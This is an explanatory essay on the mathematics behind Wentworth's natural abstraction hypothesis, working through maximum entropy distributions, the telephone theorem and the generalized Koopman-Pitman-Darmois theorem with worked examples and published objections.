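# Maximum entropy distributions in John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

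## The hypothesis and the mathematics it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds end up with similar concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that many kinds of mind, human or artificial, learn roughly the same summaries, which are everyday concepts such as "tree" or "car". If both parts hold, researchers could hope to find human concepts inside a neural network.

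In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the claim about minds from the mathematical claim, often made alongside it, that functions of redundant or conserved information describe these summaries well. They illustrate the claim about minds with a rotating gear. One mind may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but no mind tracks the thermal jitter of one particular atom in it. Maximum entropy distributions are part of the mathematics, and they can't show whether a given mind learns a given concept.

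Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. The molecules bounce off one another, and each collision multiplies any error in a prediction of their paths. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Twelve bounces turn an error the size of an atom into an error the size of the disk. Molecules in a gas collide billions of times a second, so an observer with any error in the starting positions soon can't usefully predict where a given molecule is. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do not change, so an observer who knew them at the start still knows them later. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth concludes that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas by the same few numbers, because nothing else about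 it remains predictable.

Forum users have disagreed about how quickly everything else becomes unpredictable. Kwa (2024), in *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, imagined a forecaster who knows the position and velocity of every atom in a cubic metre of argon, except for an error of one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) in the position of one atom. Kwa argued that after 20 seconds this forecaster could not say with even 51% confidence which half of the box holds more atoms. Another user, habryka, expected the forecaster to be right more than 99.999% of the time. In a real gas, sound waves and slow eddies last through a great many collisions, so the simple version of the example, in which only conserved quantities survive, applies only over long times.

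### Basic terms

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. In the gas, the mutual information between a molecule's rough position now and its rough position an hour from now is practically zero.

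A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a hundred times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, because the order of heads and tails adds no further information about it.

A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which each variable depends directly only on its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing into it. The joint probability is therefore a product with one factor per variable, P[X] = Πᵢ P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i)], where pa(i) are the parents of variable i. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the two are independent once the blanket's values are known. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth gives the example of a box that someone closes and later opens. Its contents can affect the rest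 of the world only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and opened.

### The maximum entropy form

Suppose we know only that some function f of a variable X has the average E[f(X)] = μ. Many distributions have this average. The maximum entropy distribution is the one that leaves X most uncertain, so it adds as little information as possible beyond the constraint.

To find it, one maximises the entropy with Lagrange multipliers, a standard device that adds each constraint to the quantity being maximised, with an adjustable weight. Here there are two constraints, since the probabilities must also add up to 1:

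−Σ P[x] ln P[x] + λ₀(Σ P[x] − 1) + λ·(Σ P[x] f(x) − μ)

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each P[x] is zero, so

−ln P[x] − 1 + λ₀ + λ·f(x) = 0

and P[x] = exp(λ₀ − 1)·exp(λ·f(x)). The first factor is the same for every outcome and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives the general form:

P[X] = exp(λ·f(X)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ·f(x))

We choose λ so that the average of f equals μ. Both f and λ may be lists of numbers, in which case λ·f is their dot product. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the only maximum. The distributions obtained by fixing f and varying λ form an exponential family.

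For example, suppose X takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and has mean 0.5. The distributions with that mean have the form (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t), for t between 0 and 0.25. At t = 0 this is (0.5, 0.5, 0), a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, with an entropy of 1 bit. At t = 0.25 it is (0.75, 0, 0.25), with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The maximum entropy formula with f(x) = x makes each probability a fixed multiple r = exp(λ) of the one before, and the condition on the mean becomes 3r² + r − 1 = 0. This gives r ≈ 0.434 and λ ≈ −0.83, so the probabilities are about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. The coin toss has lower entropy because it excludes the value 2, which nothing in the constraint justifies.

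The multiplier λ measures how fast the maximum entropy changes as μ changes. If the mean in the example were 1, λ would be zero and all three outcomes would be equally likely. In a gas, f is the energy E(X) of a microscopic state X, and λ is −1/(k_B T), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The formula is then the Boltzmann distribution, P[X] = exp(−E(X)/(k_B T))/Z, the usual description of matter in thermal equilibrium. Constraints on a mean and a variance give the normal distribution, or bell curve.

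When some outcomes start out more likely than others, a prior distribution Q replaces the uniform one. One then minimises the relative entropy Σ P[x] log(P[x]/Q[x]), which measures how far P departs from Q, and the solution becomes Q[X]·exp(λ·f(X))/Z.

Exponential families also have small sufficient statistics. If someone draws a thousand values from the three-outcome distribution, the probability of the sequence is exp(λ·(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀))/Z¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability depends on the values only through their sum, so anyone estimating λ needs to keep only the sum. This property makes such distributions attractive for a theory of abstraction, where a few numbers are supposed to summarize a lot of detail.

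### Why such distributions are common in nature

Probabilities usually describe somebody's uncertainty, so it is odd that the measured velocities of real molecules also follow a maximum entropy distribution. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?*, explains this by chaos. The state of a gas can be treated as a list of very long numbers, the positions and velocities of its molecules, and its approximate state as their leading digits. In a chaotic system, the leading digits at later times depend on digits further along in the starting values. Wentworth gave a simple version in an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), in which the first ten binary digits now may depend on the first eleven one step ago and the first twelve two steps ago. Eventually they depend on digits that nobody has measured, and the observer's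 uncertainty about the approximate state grows.

Entropy does not grow without limit, because the dynamics leave conserved quantities such as energy unchanged. If energy is the only constraint, the natural end point is the maximum entropy distribution for that energy. The starting point has little effect on this outcome, so two observers with quite different initial beliefs converge on the same forecast. An experimenter who prepares the gas repeatedly will see Boltzmann-distributed results, unless the apparatus somehow puts a special pattern into the least significant digits of the initial state.

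The argument favours leading digits, but a different sort of mind might prefer another way of approximating a state. Wentworth answers that physical quantities mostly depend smoothly on one another. The first digits of x² can be computed from the first digits of x, whereas the later digits of x² depend on both the early and late digits of x. Instruments therefore tend to pick up leading digits first, and nobody would build a thermometer that gave the fifth digit of the temperature without the first four. Heninger, commenting on the post, gave the interferometer as an exception. An interferometer, such as the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, splits a laser beam, sends the halves along two paths and recombines them. It measures tiny changes in the difference between the path lengths without measuring how many whole wavelengths long either path is.

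The explanation also doesn't match the formula, because conservation fixes the energy at an exact value, while the Boltzmann distribution comes from a constraint on the average energy. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth called this the real puzzle, since one can imagine many kinds of constraint, yet the common distributions keep coming from constraints on averages.

For a large system the difference is negligible. The total energy of a gas is a sum over many small regions, and regions far enough apart are nearly independent, so their fluctuations largely cancel. For a mole of a simple gas under the Boltzmann distribution, the total energy typically differs from its mean by about one part in a trillion. Nearly all the probability is therefore spread almost evenly over a thin shell around the exact energy, which is nearly what an exact constraint would give. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes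 in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) that the entropies per particle under the two constraints become equal as the number of particles grows.

Shalizi also shows how the exponential form arises in a small part of a large system whose total energy is fixed at E. When the part is in state x, with energy e(x), its surroundings have energy E − e(x). The probability of x is proportional to the number of states available to the surroundings at that energy, which is exp(S(E − e(x))), where S is their entropy. Because e(x) is tiny compared with E, S(E − e(x)) is close to S(E) − e(x)·S′(E), where S′ is the rate at which S changes with energy. The probability of x is then proportional to exp(−S′(E)·e(x)). This is the Boltzmann distribution, with S′(E) equal to 1/(k_B T), and the derivation does not assume a constraint on an average.

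Both arguments need a large system whose distant parts are close to independent. Wentworth uses chaos to explain how information is lost over time, but in 2023 he still listed its loss across space as an open problem. A sharp peak is also not guaranteed outside physics. Shalizi points to exponential families of random graphs, which often have two peaks, with the average between them at a value that almost never occurs. For such reasons he rejects maximum entropy as a general rule for drawing conclusions from data, and treats it as a shortcut that gives good approximations under special conditions. Anyone who expects the maximum entropy form in a new setting therefore has to show that those conditions hold there.

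### One distribution or a family

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the user davidad objected that every distribution is a maximum entropy distribution for some constraint. If P gives each outcome a positive probability, then choosing f(x) = ln P[x] and λ = 1 makes exp(λ·f(x)) equal to P[x]. We therefore learn nothing about a single distribution from knowing that it has maximum entropy form.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another researcher, replied that the property still restricts a family of distributions, and gave mixtures of normal distributions as a family that he believed lacks it. The three-outcome example shows why he is right. Each distribution (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t) with all three probabilities positive is the maximum entropy distribution for a constraint chosen to suit it. But no single function f, with one multiplier that changes with t, produces all of them. Two functions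 are enough, because two numbers can specify any distribution over three outcomes. So the property restricts a family by requiring the same few functions to work for every member.

### The conjecture

Wentworth's conjecture concerns a family of this kind, with one distribution over the low-level details for each setting of the high-level summary. In 2022 he wrote it as follows:

P[low | high] = P[low] · exp(λ(high) · Σᵢ fᵢ) / Z

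Here "low" stands for all the variables of a detailed Bayes net, such as the states of individual particles, and "high" stands for the natural abstractions, such as the temperature. P[low] is the distribution over the details before anyone learns the summary, and it serves as the prior Q. Each fᵢ is a function of one variable and its parents, fᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i)), and its value may be a list of numbers. λ(high) is a list of Lagrange multipliers of the same length, and the exponent depends on the summary only through λ(high). Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 for each value of the summary.

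In an ideal gas with a uniform base, fᵢ is the kinetic energy of particle i, their sum is the total energy, and λ is −1/(k_B T). The conjecture is that trees and cars resemble the gas in this respect. This requires a short list of features, each of which is a sum of local terms, one for each variable in the net. Wentworth wrote at the time that he had no fully satisfying general argument for this form. He had two partial arguments. The first uses the telephone theorem, his result about which information survives over long distances. The second uses a generalised version of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which links small sufficient statistics to exponential families.

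## What survives over long distances: the telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line. The words usually arrive garbled, but the last player may still be able to tell roughly how long the message was. Wentworth's telephone theorem describes the same process in a Bayes net. Along an endless chain of messages, the loss of information about the start slows towards zero, and whatever remains passes from one message to the next almost unchanged. Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that this result had been the main foundation of his mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half.

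The messages are nested Markov blankets. Wentworth's example in *The Telephone Theorem* is someone who measures a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Each layer of air around the toaster separates it from everything farther out. Unpredictable disturbances such as draughts lose information about the toaster's temperature. The air also gets cooler with distance, but that alone loses no information, because anyone who knows how much the air cools with distance can work back to the toaster's temperature.

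On AXRP, Wentworth explained that the blankets may be any nested surfaces in space and time, provided that the inside affects the outside only through them. They can be packed closely or loosely, so the theorem contains no measure of distance. For the box of gas, the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Different sequences of blankets can preserve different information. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and the occupants' heart rates in another. Blankets that follow either beam preserve the information it carries. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth looked instead for information that appears in many parts of a system at once, to avoid needing a separate summary for each pair of places.

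### The proof

Let X be the start of the chain and M₁, M₂, M₃, … the blankets, each farther out than the last. Because Mₙ separates X from everything beyond it, Mₙ₊₁ adds no information about X once Mₙ is known. I(X; Mₙ) is the mutual information between X and Mₙ.

The first step is to show that this information can only fall. Together, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give exactly as much information about X as Mₙ alone. We can also count the same total as the information in Mₙ₊₁ plus whatever Mₙ adds to it. Setting the two counts equal gives

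I(X; Mₙ) − I(X; Mₙ₊₁) = I(X; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

The middle term is the information Mₙ gives about X when Mₙ₊₁ is already known. This is the amount lost in going from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁, and it can't be negative.

One reader objected that real conversations are not like this, since a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. But the speaker still remembers the word, and a proper blanket has to include that memory, because any information that can be recovered later must still be in the blanket.

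Mutual information never increases along the chain and can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit if it starts out finite. The total loss is therefore at most I(X; M₁), so the losses far along the chain must be very small.

Now consider what an observer at the nth blanket needs to remember. Define

fₙ(Mₙ) = P[X | Mₙ]

This function outputs a whole probability distribution, the observer's best forecast of X. It is a sufficient statistic because two states of the blanket that lead to the same forecast are equally informative about X. It is also minimal because the observer can work out the forecast from any other sufficient statistic, so any other sufficient statistic contains at least as much detail.

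The loss in each step equals the average relative entropy between the old forecast and the new one. More generally, for any two blankets n and n + k,

I(X; Mₙ) − I(X; Mₙ₊ₖ) = average of Σ P[x | Mₙ] log(P[x | Mₙ]/P[x | Mₙ₊ₖ])

For large n, the left side is close to zero however large k is, so the forecast at blanket n is close to the forecasts at all later blankets. The forecasts therefore converge. Closeness between neighbouring forecasts alone would not guarantee this, since many tiny changes could still add up to a large drift.

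If no information at all is lost between two blankets, their forecasts are equal with probability 1:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. The functions can be the forecasts or any reversible relabelling of them, so if the forecast depends only on the energy of a gas, the constraint amounts to conservation of energy. Conversely, if two functions of neighbouring blankets are always equal, and X depends on each blanket only through them, then both blankets contain the same information about X. Wentworth had found this part about ten weeks before the rest but dropped it because he thought it applied only to deterministic systems. He returned to it when he noticed that mutual information along nested blankets has to level off.

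Lawrence Chan supplied the formal proof for *Natural Abstractions*. It covers chains of variables that are either discrete or have a probability density, and shows that each fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic for X and that the sequence converges in probability to some random variable. This means that, for any margin of error, the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from its limit by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows. Neighbouring blankets may never agree exactly.

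### Copying a length of string

Suppose someone cuts a piece of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts a third piece to match the second, and continues in this way. The original lengths vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and each cut adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Both follow normal distributions. Variances of independent errors add, so the nth copy equals the original plus an error with variance n, and the information it keeps is

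I = ½ log₂(1 + 9/n)

The first copy has 1.66 bits of information about the original, the tenth has 0.46 and the hundredth has 0.06, and this amount approaches zero as the copying continues. Someone who measures the hundredth copy can guess the original to within a standard deviation of 2.87 mm, barely better than the 3 mm before measuring.

In Wentworth's version, the cutter makes two new strings from every existing one. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, each with its own accumulated error, and the best way to estimate the original is to average them. In the first round the average picks up the mean of two independent errors, with a variance of ½. In the second it picks up the mean of four, with a variance of ¼. The total variance after n rounds is

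½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

This never exceeds 1. The strings contain 2.12 bits of information about the original after one round, 1.85 after two, and 1.66 in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In that limit, the average is as informative as one direct copy of the original and narrows the uncertainty about the original from 3 mm to about 0.95 mm.

The average is the quantity in the deterministic constraint, but because the errors are continuous, it has zero probability of being exactly the same in two successive rounds. It typically shifts by 0.02 mm between the tenth and eleventh rounds, and by 0.0007 mm between the twentieth and twenty-first. Wentworth discussed this in the original post under the heading "The Big Loophole", but in a summary about three weeks later he described the surviving quantities as exactly equal between two parts of the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner warned in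 2023 that readers who had seen only such summaries could easily miss the difference.

Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves an average of independent errors, as this one does, but that can't be true without further conditions. A cutter who makes a single copy each time, but halves the typical error at every step, also preserves information about the original forever, without any averaging. Noise in nature rarely shrinks this way, though, and quantities much more commonly become reliable by averaging over many parts.

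### What the theorem leaves open

Leon Lang, who later co-wrote *Natural Abstractions*, commented under *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological" to him, though he had not found the proof trivial. He summarized the theorem in two points. First, to predict X from a distant blanket, one only needs to keep the conditional distribution of X given that blanket. Second, those conditional distributions stop changing in the long run. The first point is true of any two variables, and the second follows because a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking at a steady rate.

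Lang's description is fair to the theorem as proved. Indeed, a standard result in probability theory, Lévy's downward theorem, implies that the forecast probability of any given event converges with probability 1, even if the mutual information is infinite. Wentworth hoped to replace the conditional distributions with more useful quantities, such as a temperature, a volume or an average length, which researchers could find by looking for constraints between neighbouring layers. That would be far easier than computing long-range distributions. Lang replied that he had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system, and the proof doesn't provide a method, because the only fₙ it constructs is the long-range distribution itself.

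The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the summary. If each player in the game of telephone passes on a perfect copy of an encyclopaedia, the chain satisfies the theorem and the summary is the encyclopaedia. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection in 2023 to Wentworth's claim that, according to the theorem, distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. Wentworth replied that the claim was too strong. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying few dimensions, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

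Even the box of gas can have an enormous summary. Newton's laws are reversible, so in a perfectly isolated Newtonian gas, the exact state of all the molecules at one moment fixes their exact state at every earlier moment. For a mole of gas, the summary would then be a list of more than 10²⁴ positions and velocities. It shrinks to energy, molecule count and volume only if something adds noise. Wentworth's post relies on quantum uncertainty, amplified by chaos, for that noise.

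Filan raised a similar point on AXRP. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts, two different initial states always lead to two different later states, so it is unclear where information could be lost. Wentworth answered that information is lost between the system and the observer, whose instruments can't distinguish a ball in one place from a ball a nanometre to the side. This explains why people can't predict the gas, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to an isolated gas in the way Wentworth wanted, because the measured digits alone are not a Markov blanket. The unmeasured digits also connect the past to the future.

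Lang raised another difficulty, which is that the theorem summarizes the distant end of the chain. The function fₙ keeps what a distant blanket reveals about X, but a theory of concepts such as "tree" also needs a function of the tree that keeps what matters to distant things. Lang doubted that the theorem justifies discarding details of nearby objects, and the single chain of strings supports his doubt. Given an original of length x, the forecast for the hundredth copy is a bell curve centred on x. Every original length gives a slightly different forecast, so an exact summary must keep the full length, even though the hundredth copy has only 0.06 bits of information about it. A useful theory would have to allow small errors in the forecast and quantify how much detail they let us drop.

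### From the theorem to maximum entropy

In 2021 Wentworth considered the role of exponential families the biggest remaining question about how to represent abstractions. The following year he proposed what he called the "maxent telephone argument", which starts from how the forecast of X changes between blankets:

P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σ P[X | Mₙ]·P[Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁]

The sum runs over the possible states of Mₙ. An observer at blanket n + 1 does not know which of these states occurred, so the new forecast is a weighted average, or mixture, of the old ones.

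Mixing raises entropy on average. Suppose two earlier forecasts for a coin are equally likely, one giving heads a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.5. Their entropies are 0 and 1 bit. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.75 and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81 in the case where the earlier forecast was even, but the average over both cases rises from 0.5 to 0.81. This restates the first step of the telephone theorem, since the average entropy of the forecast equals the entropy of X minus I(X; Mₙ).

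Some quantities may stay the same despite the mixing. The new forecast is linear in the old ones, so Wentworth expected conserved quantities to be linear in the probabilities too. These are averages, E[f(X) | Mₙ] = Σ f(x)·P[x | Mₙ], and such an average is conserved if it has the same value at the next blanket with probability 1. This would explain why the constraints behind common distributions are constraints on averages, a question he raised on AXRP.

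He then argued that the entropy of everything else should keep rising, until the forecast is as uncertain as the conserved averages allow. The result is the maximum entropy form, with the prior P[X] as its base:

P[X | Mₙ] = P[X]·exp(λ(Mₙ)·f(X))/Z

Wentworth described the argument as hand-wavy and not a proof. He also identified a gap between its conclusion and his conjecture, which needs features that are sums of local terms. In the telephone theorem, information travels along a single line of blankets. The argument does not use how X is spread out in space, so it does not imply that f is a sum of local terms. Wentworth said the result is easy to verify by computer for small systems and that he had done so, but he gave no details of the systems or the test.

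### Why the form alone says little

The argument depends on a contrast between averages that are conserved and everything else, but this contrast disappears in the limit. Once the forecast of X stops changing, so does the average of every bounded function of X. Fixing all those averages leaves only one possible distribution, so it trivially has maximum entropy.

We can also write down the features explicitly. Let F be the quantity that survives, and suppose that it takes m different values and that every outcome x has positive probability under each of them. For each value k, define a feature

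gₖ(x) = ln(P[x | F = k]/P[x])

Then P[X | F = k] = P[X]·exp(gₖ(X)). This is the maximum entropy form with Z = 1, a multiplier of 1 on gₖ and a multiplier of 0 on the other features. The derivation doesn't use any property of the chain.

For example, suppose X has three outcomes and F has two equally likely values. Let the probabilities of the outcomes be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when F = 1 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when F = 2. The prior is their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The first feature takes the values 0.51, 0 and −0.69, and the second takes the values −1.10, 0 and 0.41. These two features reproduce both distributions exactly, and the same method would work for any positive probabilities.

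This extends davidad's objection from one distribution to a family of m distributions. It also means that if the surviving quantity in a small system takes only a few values, a test on that system will succeed whether or not the argument is right, unless the tester restricts the number of features or requires them to be sums of local terms.

The form becomes informative when F takes many values and a few features cover all of them. The gas meets this standard, since its energy can take an enormous number of values but the Boltzmann distribution needs only one feature. So do the branching strings. If a is the limiting average in millimetres, measured from the mean length, and X is the original length measured in the same way, then

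P[X | a] = P[X]·exp(−(X − a)²/2)/Z = P[X]·exp(aX − X²/2)/Z′

The term in a² does not involve X, so it goes into the constant Z′. That leaves two features, X and X², for infinitely many values of a.

This depends on the normal errors. Consider a single chain of strings in which the first copy has an error from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, and every later copy is perfect. The telephone theorem applies, and the surviving quantity is still one number, the length a of the first copy. But now

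P[X | a] = P[X]·exp(−ln(1 + (X − a)²))/Z

No finite list of features of X, with multipliers that depend on a, can reproduce the logarithm for every a, because each new value of a gives a curve that is not a weighted sum of the earlier curves and a constant. The chain is artificial, but slower mixing would not necessarily remove the problem. In the branching example, half of the final variance comes from the first round of cuts. A single-number summary can therefore survive forever without giving the short list of features that Wentworth's conjecture requires.

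## When a small summary forces the exponential form: the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

A small surviving quantity doesn't guarantee the exponential form. In the Cauchy example, a single number survived forever without producing it. Wentworth's second argument also assumes that the low-level details have a small sufficient statistic for the surviving quantity, which statisticians have known since the 1930s is a strong requirement.

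### The classical theorem

Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently published versions of the theorem in 1935 and 1936. Suppose someone takes n independent readings from the same distribution P[x | θ], where θ is unknown. For most families of distributions, a longer sample needs a longer summary. If D numbers are always enough, however large n becomes, then under two conditions the family must be exponential:

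P[x | θ] = h(x)·exp(λ(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here g(x) is a list of at most D features, and the summary is the sum of g over all the readings. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, g(x) = (x, x²), so two sums are enough for any number of readings. If the readings have Cauchy errors around θ, no such g exists, and an exact summary has to keep every reading.

One condition is that the range of possible readings must not depend on θ. The uniform distribution between 0 and θ breaks this condition. Every reading below θ has the same density, 1/θ, so the data only rule out values of θ smaller than the largest reading, which is therefore a sufficient statistic for any n. But the family is not exponential, because an exponential is never zero and so all members of an exponential family have the same range.

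The other condition is that the summary must be a reasonably smooth function of the data. Otherwise we could pack two numbers, or a thousand, into one by interleaving their digits, as when 0.123… and 0.456… become 0.142536…. For a similar reason, Wentworth's version covers only continuous variables. A single integer can record a thousand coin tosses, so limiting the summary's number of dimensions would not restrict how much it could record about them.

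### Wentworth's generalization

The parts of a tree or a car are neither identical nor independent. In July 2021 Wentworth published a version of the theorem, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem or gKPD, for variables that differ from one another and interact. Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ form a Bayes net once the unknown Θ is given. If they have a D-dimensional sufficient statistic for Θ, then

P[X | Θ] = exp(λ(Θ)·Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i))) / Z(Θ) × Π P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i), Θ₀] × Π P[Xⱼ | X_pa(j), Θ]

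The sum and the first product run over most of the variables, and Θ₀ is any fixed reference value of Θ. The last product runs over a set of exception variables, which may depend on Θ in any way. If Θ is a high-level summary such as a temperature, this is close to Wentworth's conjecture, and the features are already sums of local terms.

The proof is easiest to follow when the variables are independent given Θ. It begins by comparing each value θ with the reference value θ₀:

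ln(P[X | θ]/P[X | θ₀]) = Σᵢ ln(P[Xᵢ | θ]/P[Xᵢ | θ₀])

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per variable. The left side can be viewed as a list with an entry for every possible θ. Because the summary is sufficient, its D numbers determine the whole list.

The next step comes from Wentworth's *The Additive Summary Equation* (2021), which works out when a sum can be computed from a D-dimensional summary. A small nudge to any one variable moves the list in some direction. Since the list depends on the data only through D numbers, at most D of the n directions can be independent. At a point where the number of independent directions is largest, we can choose a set of at most D variables whose nudges produce those directions. If we hold these variables fixed while the others vary, their directions stay the same, because each depends only on its own variable.

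Whatever value any other variable takes, its direction must still be a combination of the fixed ones, because otherwise there would be more independent directions than the maximum. Adding up the small changes shows that the variable's term has the exponential form, a combination of the same few lists with weights gᵢ(Xᵢ), plus a constant. The argument does not cover the terms of the variables held fixed, so those variables, at most D of them, may be exceptions.

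In a Bayes net each term also involves the variable's parents, so the direction of a nudge depends on the variable's Markov blanket. Keeping the chosen directions fixed requires freezing the blankets too, and every term that contains a frozen variable may be an exception. Each group of exceptions therefore consists of a variable, its blanket and the children of the blanket. If blankets have k members, Wentworth's rough bound is k²D exceptions. He takes k = 6 from a circuit of NAND logic gates, where each gate has two inputs, two outputs and two other gates that share those outputs. With D = 10 the bound is 360. Counting the members of a group directly gives at most 15 in such a circuit, or 150 exceptions in total. Either number is small in a net with millions of variables, but a variable directly connected to most of the others could make most of the net an exception, so the theorem is useful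 only for sparse nets.

Leon Lang wrote out a formal proof of the theorem for *Natural Abstractions*, though some of its regularity conditions still needed clarifying. He also extended the theorem to Markov random fields, where a graph without arrows connects the variables and their joint probability is a product of factors over groups of neighbouring variables.

### Twenty instruments

Suppose twenty instruments measure the same quantity θ. Nineteen have independent normal errors with standard deviations σᵢ, and the last has a Cauchy error. With θ₀ = 0, the term for a normal instrument is

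θ·xᵢ/σᵢ² − θ²/(2σᵢ²)

The second part contains no data and goes into Z. The first part is a multiplier, θ, times a feature, xᵢ/σᵢ², so the nineteen readings enter only through the weighted sum of xᵢ/σᵢ². For a Cauchy error of scale 1, the term is

ln(1 + x₂₀²) − ln(1 + (x₂₀ − θ)²)

No finite list of features can reproduce this for every θ, so the summary has to include x₂₀ itself along with the weighted sum. For a summary of two numbers, the theorem allows up to two exceptions, and here the Cauchy instrument is the only one.

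Each additional instrument with Cauchy errors adds one number to the summary and one exception. If all twenty instruments have Cauchy errors, D equals 20, so every variable may be an exception and the theorem no longer restricts anything.

There are no exceptions if the variables are independent and identically distributed and D is smaller than n. At least one variable then follows the exponential form, and because the variables are interchangeable, all of them must. This version holds for a single sample of fixed size, whereas the classical theorem applies only if the summary stays small as the sample grows. The general theorem also allows the summary to grow slowly. In Wentworth's example, someone measures a car's wheels, axle, gears and cylinders. A measurement that gives a new kind of information adds a number to the summary, but such measurements become rarer over time.

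Real summaries usually lose a little information, and Wentworth expected them to give an approximately exponential form. He called the proof's methods "smooth" but did not give an error bound. The Cauchy distribution shows that such a bound would need care. Given a thousand Cauchy readings, the most likely value of θ keeps nearly all the information about θ, but no exponential form with a short list of features fits the Cauchy family for all values of θ. An approximate exponential form holds only over the narrow range of θ that is plausible given the readings.

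### Two objections

Nate Soares, who had earlier worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that gKPD assumes most of what it is supposed to explain. He thought that the exponential form follows easily once a small summary of the details exists, and that the hard part is explaining why the world has so many small summaries and how to find them.

Soares also published an earlier exchange in which Wentworth suggested that it was enough for Θ to be small. The twenty Cauchy instruments are a counterexample, since θ is one number but its sufficient statistic contains all twenty readings. Wentworth agreed that he had been confusing the size of Θ with the size of the summary, and that this left a large gap in his theorems. gKPD is still informative despite Soares's objection, because it is not obvious in advance that a small summary should restrict the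 shape of a distribution. But the theorem can't explain why we should expect abstractions to be small.

A different objection appears in the essay *KPD is a weak obstruction*, whose author argues that the classical theorem depends too heavily on independence. The essay constructs families of the form

P[X | λ] = Q[X]·h(λ·T(X))

where h can be a power law or another function instead of an exponential. The parameter λ meets the data only through T(X), so T is still a sufficient statistic. These families come from replacing relative entropy with other measures of how far one distribution departs from another.

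A simpler case shows the same effect. Suppose that all twenty instruments have normal errors and hang from the same vibrating beam, so that they share one unknown noise level. Averaging over the noise level, with a standard choice of prior, gives a density proportional to

(1 + Σ(xᵢ − θ)²/ν)^(−(ν + 20)/2)

where ν describes how well the observer knows the noise level in advance. Expanding the square shows that only Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ² matter. Two numbers are enough for any number of instruments, but the family is not exponential.

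This is consistent with gKPD, because each reading carries information about the noise in all the others, which makes the net dense. If the observer treats the noise level as part of Θ, the readings are again independent given Θ and follow a normal family, with features x and x². The objection is therefore stronger against the classical theorem than against Wentworth's, which assumes a sparse net instead of independence.

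A commenter asked the essay's author how to recognise real systems that follow the new families. The author replied partly that power laws are common in nature and that exponential families exclude them. Exponential families can in fact include power laws, because a constraint on the average of ln x gives exp(λ ln x) = x^λ.

### Redundant information

To apply gKPD to abstractions, Wentworth needed the details to remain a sparse net once the abstraction is known. He tried to derive this from his 2022 definition of abstractions as redundant information, meaning information that many separate parts of a system contain. For example, any small patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed.

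The definition of redundant information uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a variable, discards its value, and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. Redundant information is whatever the final state still reveals about the initial state. Wentworth was interested in this lasting information, although statisticians normally want the influence of the starting point to disappear quickly.

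For example, take a coin and a perfect written record of how it landed. Redrawing either one given the other always restores the original result, so the result never changes. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of flipping the result. After ten redraws, the latest value agrees with the original record about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

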